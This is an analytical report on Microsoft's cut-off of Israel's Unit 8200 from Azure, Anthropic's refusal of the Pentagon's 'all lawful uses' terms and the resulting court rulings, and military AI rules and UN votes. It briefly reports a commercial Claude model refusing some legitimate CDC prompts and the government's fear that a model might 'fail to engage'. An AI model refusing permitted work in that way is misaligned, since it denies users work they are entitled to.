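Microsoft's customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, which does roughly the same work as the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's service for renting storage and computing power. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published by one of the partners, +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources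 and on leaked Microsoft documents.

According to these sources, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customized area within Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and it aimed to use Azure to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though outsiders cannot tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said it had also saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

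Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. The army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to believe, because Microsoft had already acknowledged selling cloud services to Israel's defence ministry.

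### The review that found no breach

In February 2025, before the August investigation, the Associated Press had already reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence gathered through mass surveillance. According to Fortune, the AP also found that the military's use of commercial AI had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

Some of Microsoft's staff were already protesting. A group called No Azure for Apartheid held sit-ins and encampments to demand that the company cut its ties with Israel. In April an employee interrupted a speech by the head of Microsoft's AI division, and the company fired that employee and another protester, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*. In May an engineer shouted at Nadella during his speech at the company's annual conference.

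That month Microsoft (2025) published the result of a first review, which it had conducted with help from an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft summarized those terms as forbidding customers to inflict harm or to affect people in ways the law prohibits, and did not mention mass surveillance. It also said that militaries typically use their own or defence suppliers' software for the kinds of surveillance its staff were asking about.

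The reviewers had depended on people who had reasons to say little. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research body, argues in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people told the reviewers the least. Some Microsoft engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, and staff in Israel, including veterans of Unit 8200, seemed to understand its military purpose.

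The pressure continued after the review. In July, 60 investors asked Microsoft to examine how it handled customers who misused its AI. Their shares were worth $80 million in total, too little to threaten a company of Microsoft's size, but the request added to the bad publicity. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* recounts that protesters later occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and that the company fired four employees.

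### What Microsoft disabled

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said that its standard terms prohibited the conduct the Guardian had described. On 25 September Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the lawyers had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to one unit of the ministry, and the cloud storage and AI services they included.

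Smith did not name the unit, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press whether it was Unit 8200. The company also would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the same work to another of its hundreds of Azure subscriptions, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

Most of the business continued. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services, and AI services including language translation. The Associated Press had reported that the military used Azure to translate intercepted calls. Microsoft thus kept selling the ministry the kinds of services it had withdrawn from one unit, and relied on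 its terms to prevent the same use.

Smith stated the rule as "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" and said Microsoft had applied it in every country for more than two decades. He said Microsoft was acting to ensure compliance with its terms, without saying outright that the ministry had broken the rule. Microsoft later said it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was permitted, but did not say how the ministry had responded.

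### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft made its decision without opening any of the ministry's files. In its statements, the company distinguishes, though not always clearly, between what it could not see and what it chose not to look at.

| Information | Whether Microsoft examined it |
|---|---|
| Its own financial records, internal documents, emails and messages | Yes |
| The ministry's consumption of Azure storage and AI services | Yes, through Microsoft's business records |
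| The content the ministry stored on Azure | No, because Microsoft had promised customers privacy |
| How the ministry used Microsoft software on its own servers and devices | No, because Microsoft has no view of these |
| The ministry's work on the Israeli government cloud | No, because other companies run it |

Microsoft has good reason to promise its customers privacy. Hospitals and banks could hardly use a cloud provider that searched their files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. Smith also told staff that privacy had "business value", because customers need to trust the service. But in this case the promise protected an army's collection of other people's private calls. It also prevented Microsoft from listening to recordings to confirm a breach. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

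Microsoft still had plenty of indirect evidence. Its engineers had built a special storage area for an agency that intercepts communications, and an internal document described daily contact with the unit. An Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest. Although privacy kept Microsoft from proving what the files contained, it didn't prevent headquarters from asking, and nobody there did.

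### Acting only after exposure

The Guardian's article gave Microsoft new facts and a new threat to its reputation on the same day, so the timing of the decision fits both the interest-and-power view and the commitment view. Microsoft emphasized the facts, calling the allegations "additional and precise" when it ordered the second review, and they were more detailed than those of February. But the first reviewers also had access to Microsoft's own records of the ministry's storage, so a company determined to enforce its rule would probably have found more in the spring.

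Microsoft also had a legal reason to act. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing similar legislation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cited a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that the military's possible breaches could expose Microsoft to legal and regulatory risks in Europe. Cutting off the unit reduced those risks and might also calm the staff.

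Microsoft gave up little immediately by cutting off Unit 8200. Datamation reports that the unit moved the surveillance data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article, and Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also reports that the data was gone before Microsoft cut the unit off. By late September, Microsoft was mainly giving up the unit's future business, and it may already have lost much of that.

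Microsoft's blame for the earlier years depends partly on who in the company knew how the unit was using Azure. Daily Sabah reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had investigated whether staff at its Israeli subsidiary had fully informed headquarters about that use (*Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*). The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left after the inquiry. Several other managers also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the business. Microsoft's final report mentions none of this, and the evidence about what Haimovich told his superiors comes from the press.

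If local managers hid the truth, headquarters has a partial excuse, but on Pettit's account only if its ignorance was unavoidable. Microsoft could have asked harder questions before building private data storage for an intelligence agency. Its leaders also had a commercial reason not to ask. Nadella had called the partnership "critical", according to the leaked documents. Nothing published so far shows that he or Smith knew about the recordings, but a company can profit from a breach for years without its leaders deciding to allow it.

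The written rule still seems to have made a difference. Without it, Microsoft could have told the Guardian that what a lawful government stores is that government's own business. Once Microsoft had said publicly that its terms prohibited such storage, it could only deny the reports, act on them, or openly tolerate a breach. After its own lawyers found supporting evidence, it could no longer plausibly deny them. A company that cared only about its reputation would respond to that pressure too, so the episode is better evidence that outsiders can use a stated principle to put pressure on a company than that Microsoft cares about the principle.

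The rule also limited what the critics could win. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. In Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), a coalition of rights groups asked the company to suspend any business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies. But Microsoft had promised only to prevent certain uses, and it disabled only the services that it had evidence were being used in those ways. Neither Smith's message nor the final report addressed the claim that the army had used the recordings to plan air strikes.

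In August 2025 Microsoft promised to publish the second review's factual findings. The final report, ten months later, repeats in a few sentences what Smith had already said and adds that the lawyers' findings had not changed. It omits the number of subscriptions and the amount of data involved. No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a "sham" (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*). That is too harsh, because the review led Microsoft to withdraw services, but the published findings contain too little detail for outsiders to check its conclusions.

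The report's plans for preventing another failure are more useful. Microsoft is strengthening its checks before signing national security contracts, which The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) also describes. It will review its policies when a conflict or a customer's project changes, and give staff more guidance on what customers may do. Employees can now anonymously report concerns about how its technology is used, so an engineer who recognizes intercepted calls could warn headquarters without going through local managers. Microsoft will also review how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries, which may matter a great deal if secrecy rules stop staff from telling the company what a customer is doing.

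### A customer with other suppliers

Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon Web Services. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites the Guardian's report that the unit intended to transfer some of its databases there, and Microsoft's final report also mentions press accounts of a move to a competitor. These accounts do not show that Amazon received the data. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities. The official had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is plausible if the army had already moved the archive.

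The unit might have managed without any cloud company. One source told +972 Magazine that buying its own servers would have cost the unit considerably less than using Azure, although others said the archive was too large for military servers alone. Either way, Microsoft's refusal probably delayed and inconvenienced the army without ending the surveillance. Project Maven had also continued after Google withdrew from it.

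A firm's refusal is more effective when other firms are likely to refuse too. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies could host the archive and each independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing. The army would have a 12.5 percent chance of failing to find a host, rising to 25 percent once Microsoft had refused. If Microsoft's example also raised the other two companies' chances of refusing to 80 percent each, the army's chance of failing would be 64 percent. This effect shows why campaigners cared about the example Microsoft set. An Amnesty researcher quoted by SiliconANGLE called its conduct a "wake-up call" to other suppliers.

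Amazon and Google have given little sign of following Microsoft. EFF, an American digital rights group, called Microsoft's decision a positive step and asked both companies how they were keeping their own human rights promises, but neither gave a substantive answer. They also have more to lose, because under Project Nimbus, which both joined in 2021, they agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep official data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. Of the three big cloud companies, only Microsoft had no special agreement with the Israeli government, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft may therefore have acted differently as much because of its weaker contractual ties and its European servers as because of stronger principles.

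A refusal can be right even if it does not stop the harm. Microsoft is responsible for what it supplies, whatever Amazon does, much as an accountant is right not to falsify a company's books even if the company can hire someone who will. But a customer who can easily leave will tend to choose suppliers that ask fewer questions, and the more scrupulous firm then loses both the contract and its influence. Some customers may decide not to depend on foreign suppliers at all. According to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), the decision strengthened Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's argument that Israel should become self-sufficient in its security industries.

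By May 2026, defence computing units had reportedly moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The cut-off was probably not the only reason, since Nimbus already encouraged public bodies to use those two companies. The Jerusalem Post reported that the ministry and Microsoft both wanted to renew their contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale, with Microsoft mainly supplying simple products such as desktop software.

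## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Whereas Microsoft cut off a foreign customer that had already moved its data, Anthropic refused terms set by its own government, which was threatening to shut it out of far more business than the contract was worth. Anthropic and the government then went to court, where their emails and sworn statements became public. Judge Rita Lin relied on this evidence in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is the most detailed account of the dispute. The government did not contest most of the facts in the order.

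### From a usage policy to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

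For a long time the government had no problem with these limits. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it top secret clearance. The July 2025 contract followed, with the limits in force.

The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model that the military had installed. Claude Gov had a tool that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude to sift through Americans' records in bulk, the company would probably never have known. Anthropic was therefore defending a promise that it would have had to trust the Pentagon to keep. Such a promise still has some value, because officials often follow written rules that nobody is checking, and an official who objected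 to a use could point to the contract.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", a clause that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made mandatory for the department's AI contracts the following January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March, Amodei and the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording by email.

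Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. More capable models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons but would worsen the legal problem with surveillance.

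At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential.

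Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract.

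### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in which it accepted the disputed clause. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published forbid its models to direct autonomous weapons on their own only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The original wording on surveillance likewise relied on constitutional and statutory limits that already bound the Pentagon.

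OpenAI says its contract freezes those rules as they stood at signing. This adds to existing law only if the rules later change, but Anthropic objected that the law was already too weak.

After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement. Altman conceded that the company had rushed its announcement and looked opportunistic. The new wording bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its service without a further change to the contract.

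The term on bought data is the most valuable part of the amendment. If it means what it seems to mean, OpenAI obtained a limit that the law doesn't impose. But the same passage describes the limit as consistent with applicable law, which a government lawyer might read as allowing anything the law allows. The words "intentional" and "deliberate" also leave room for an analyst who collects Americans' data while looking for something else. Outsiders can't settle what the term means without seeing the rest of the contract.

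In a memo to staff, which The Information published on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them lies. He was criticizing a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost, and he wrote before the amendment. He also passed over a weakness in Anthropic's own position. OpenAI accepted looser wording but could run its own safety software, while Anthropic insisted on stricter wording that it had no means of enforcing. Which arrangement protects the public better depends on whether OpenAI would block a request that the Pentagon said was lawful, and no such case is publicly known.

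### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes that send legal challenges to different courts, so on 9 March the company sued in both California and Washington. Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that it spoke on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same anyway. Lin found much of the evidence of motive in the government's own words. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner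 through the press". Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

The government replied that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that it had acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. That is a reasonable point about timing, but the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for about two years without raising a supply chain concern. Its lawyers also told the court that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that, if so, signing would not have removed the supposed danger.

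She also found that the designation did not fit the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress wrote it to address hidden threats such as malicious code, but Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, which assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The record contained no evidence that anyone had considered a milder measure. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

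The government's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off before or during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from future updates. In April, while the government was still defending the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with the government really believing that the company was a saboteur.

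Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to lawfully end its contracts with the company and buy AI elsewhere.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

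This statute defines supply chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The majority reasoned that when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, it is manipulating how Claude works. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the judges held that the law applies to what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas credited the company with "noble intentions".

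| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's announcement on X and the first designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for it |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
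| Result | Mostly unlawful; the judge granted a permanent injunction | Lawful; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The two courts drew different conclusions from the same incidents. The majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

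The majority also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's limits barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. RedState, citing press reports that Anthropic gave the court, identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive commented on the operation to a software supplier, but nobody at the company tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. A military planner could still find it unsettling that the question came up.

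The most important disagreement concerns future models. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after installation, but the company could train its next model to refuse what the contract forbade. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lin had pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. Testing may not be enough, since nobody can try every situation a war might produce. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But every supplier's models are black boxes in this sense, and in California the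 government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI of this kind.

The rulings are legally compatible because they apply different statutes to different actions, but they are harder to reconcile on motive. Perhaps the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic over the contract alone, and Trump and Hegseth added the wider ban to punish it. Yet Hegseth made both formal designations on the same day, over the same dispute. The evidence Lin sets out seems to support the finding of retaliation well for the order to all agencies and the attempted boycott, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The case for the narrower exclusion is more evenly balanced, because a customer may reasonably stop relying on a supplier that rejects its terms.

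Henderson argued that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called "a national security threat". Her concern also applies to other developers, who commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's safety software, for example, is designed to block certain uses. A future secretary could describe any of this as manipulation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling could extend the law to domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. The secretary would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary and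 that no milder measure would do, but the majority readily accepted that finding in this case.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November. The second designation remains in force, and contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

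### The case for the government

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Congress can change the law or withhold funding. The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves every existing limit on surveillance and weapons in place, so a supplier that demands more is putting its own judgement above the legislature's. Other companies might use the same power in ways that people who admire Anthropic's two limits would oppose. An owner who disliked an ally, for example, could cite his conscience in refusing to let the military use his software to defend it.

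The limits also pose a practical problem, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a system will work. "Mass" surveillance and "autonomous" weapons have no sharp boundaries, so lawyers could disagree about whether a particular use broke the contract. Michael swore that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, and an offer of exceptions is more flexible than a flat ban. But an officer under attack cannot be expected to call a company and wait for permission, so the Pentagon had good reason to reject that arrangement.

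Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute think tank, makes a careful version of this case. In his view, a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because the military then can't be certain what it can do. He also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, from groups including former military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

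Together, these arguments give the Pentagon a strong reason to buy from someone else. Anthropic never denied the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. A supplier that declines a job and leaves has not decided how the country fights. The arguments give much less support to Trump's order to civilian agencies, or to Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from its private customers. Thayer accepts that a company is free to decline, but that freedom means little if the government can ruin the company for using it.

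Anthropic's position was harder to defend in the short term, because the military had no ready substitute for Claude on its classified systems and gave itself 180 days to remove it. When a customer cannot easily replace a product, the supplier's refusal can work much like a veto, whatever the supplier intends. The government's appeal to democracy also has a weakness, because officials in the executive branch are usually the first to decide what counts as lawful, often in secret, and voters cannot punish a use of AI that they never hear about.

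### Commitment or interest

Anthropic held to its two limits after Hegseth had told Amodei the consequences of refusing. Many people would have excused the company for giving way, as Pettit excuses agents who face severe threats. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent. It produced this estimate for a lawsuit in which evidence of greater harm would help its case. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. In April the D.C. Circuit judges called the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic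 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The private emails are better evidence of commitment than the public refusal. Amodei was defending the limits to Michael in December, before the press covered the dispute. A company that wanted only the credit for having principles could have quietly accepted vaguer wording then. Amodei's offers to help the Pentagon change suppliers also count against Hegseth's charge that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power", because a company that wanted power over the military would have tried to remain indispensable.

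Self-interest could explain the refusal. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and it might have lost customers and leading researchers if it had abandoned its best-known limits under pressure. It would also have suffered if Claude had killed the wrong people. And Anthropic could hope that the government would not carry out its threat in full, or that a judge would intervene, as Lin did within a month.

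Self-interest alone can explain the refusal only if Anthropic expected to gain about as much from customers, staff and avoided accidents as it expected to lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that in February it saw a one in four chance of suffering the full penalties and expected them to cost $3 billion. The expected loss would be $750 million, or $950 million including the whole $200 million contract. That is a lot to expect back from goodwill, but it is possible for a company that depends on a small number of researchers whom its competitors would pay heavily to hire. If Anthropic thought the full penalties very unlikely, the required gain would be far smaller.

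Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the dispute. The government cited news reports of this growth from April and June to argue that the designation had done no real harm, but Lin gave the reports little weight because she had suspended the penalties by then. The growth is also poor evidence that the refusal was profitable or that profit motivated it. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and customers may have come for better models. Even if some came because of the refusal, Anthropic could not have known in February how many would.

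Other critics doubt that the principle was very demanding. RedState stresses how much military work Anthropic was willing to do, including weapons development and offensive cyber operations. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, so under the same policy Claude could help monitor people in other countries. The limit on weapons, as Anthropic explained it, would lapse once the technology became reliable. A limited principle can still be sincere, and Anthropic had never claimed to be pacifist, though someone who thinks AI should have no part in war will find little to admire here. Its stand was narrower than some of its supporters suggest, but because it had already given up the restrictions it cared about less, it is easier to believe that it meant the two it kept.

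In the same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Together, the two decisions suggest that the company was more willing to lose a customer than its place among the leading developers, though they don't show that either decision was insincere. Refusing the Pentagon did not require Anthropic to stop building better models.

A future settlement would provide more evidence. If Anthropic signed a contract with wording like OpenAI's, its critics could fairly ask what it had been protecting in February. If it won back the Pentagon's business under a contract that clearly banned searching bought data about Americans, its refusal would have secured a protection the law did not already provide.

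## Governments and their own rules for military AI

A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" leaves the limits on military AI to Congress, the courts and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wrote its own rules years before its dispute with Anthropic, but its officials can change most of them without asking Congress.

### The Pentagon's principles and the memo of January 2026

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which an advisory board had spent 15 months developing. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff must remain responsible for how they use AI, try to minimize unintended bias and understand how their systems work. Each system must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and pass tests for those uses throughout its life, and operators must be able to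 switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's AI centre, predicted that the nation that successfully put such principles into practice would lead in AI for many years. The department therefore expected to gain from its principles, so adopting them did not test whether it would give up an advantage for ethical reasons.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but a person need not approve each attack. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Some defensive systems are exempt from this requirement, such as those that shoot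 down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The directive also applies the five principles to any AI in a weapon.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for leaving the phrase about human judgement as ambiguous as it was in the 2012 directive. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the new directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The directive does not cover cyber weapons either.

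In a memo to senior leaders on 9 January 2026, Hegseth set out a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). In a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he redefined "Responsible AI". He mentioned neither the 2020 principles nor the directive, but ordered the department's chief AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

| Rule or practice | Position after the memo |
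|---|---|
| The five principles of 2020 | The memo does not repeal them, and the weapons directive incorporates them |
| Human judgement and senior approval for autonomous weapons | The memo does not repeal them, but a new board may be able to waive them |
| Testing | Still required, but Hegseth wants officials to remove "blockers" in testing and certification |
| Suppliers' own limits on use | Changed in substance: AI contracts must permit "any lawful use", with a deadline of 8 July 2026 for adding the clause |
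| The meaning of "Responsible AI" | Changed in tone and partly in substance: it now stands for models without "ideological 'tuning'" or suppliers' limits on lawful military use |

The memo repealed none of the older rules outright. OpenAI's contract, signed seven weeks later, cites the 2023 directive as current policy, so the directive was evidently still in force then. But Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The senior review of autonomous weapons comes from a directive, so the board could perhaps waive it, though no public evidence shows that it has. The memo also has a classified annex, and outsiders cannot tell whether the annex changes anything else.

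The new priorities may matter more than the board. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He wants the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. A general-purpose model that three million people can use for almost anything also hardly has "explicit, well-defined uses". The department can officially keep the principle of reliability while buying products that don't meet it.

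In its dispute with the department, Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used in autonomous weapons because it was not yet reliable enough. The department's own directive requires rigorous testing before it fields such a weapon, so on this subject the two sides may have disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could forbid it. The directive contains no similar rule on the mass surveillance of Americans.

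Hegseth justified the change by citing a race with America's adversaries, and the interest-and-power view predicts that a state will change its rules in response to a rival's progress. The older rules have survived, but this is weak evidence against that view because nobody outside the department knows how much they constrain it. The department does not routinely publish its decisions under the senior review, so the public cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon that commanders wanted.

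### Votes on autonomous weapons

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. Figures for the first vote come from *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published by the United Nations. Figures for the next two votes come from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), published by the campaign group behind Stop Killer Robots, and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), published by Stop Killer Robots. *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, in The Straits Times, gives the latest figures.

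| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completed elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The full Assembly votes again some weeks later, when more states take part. It passed the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In 2025 the result was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

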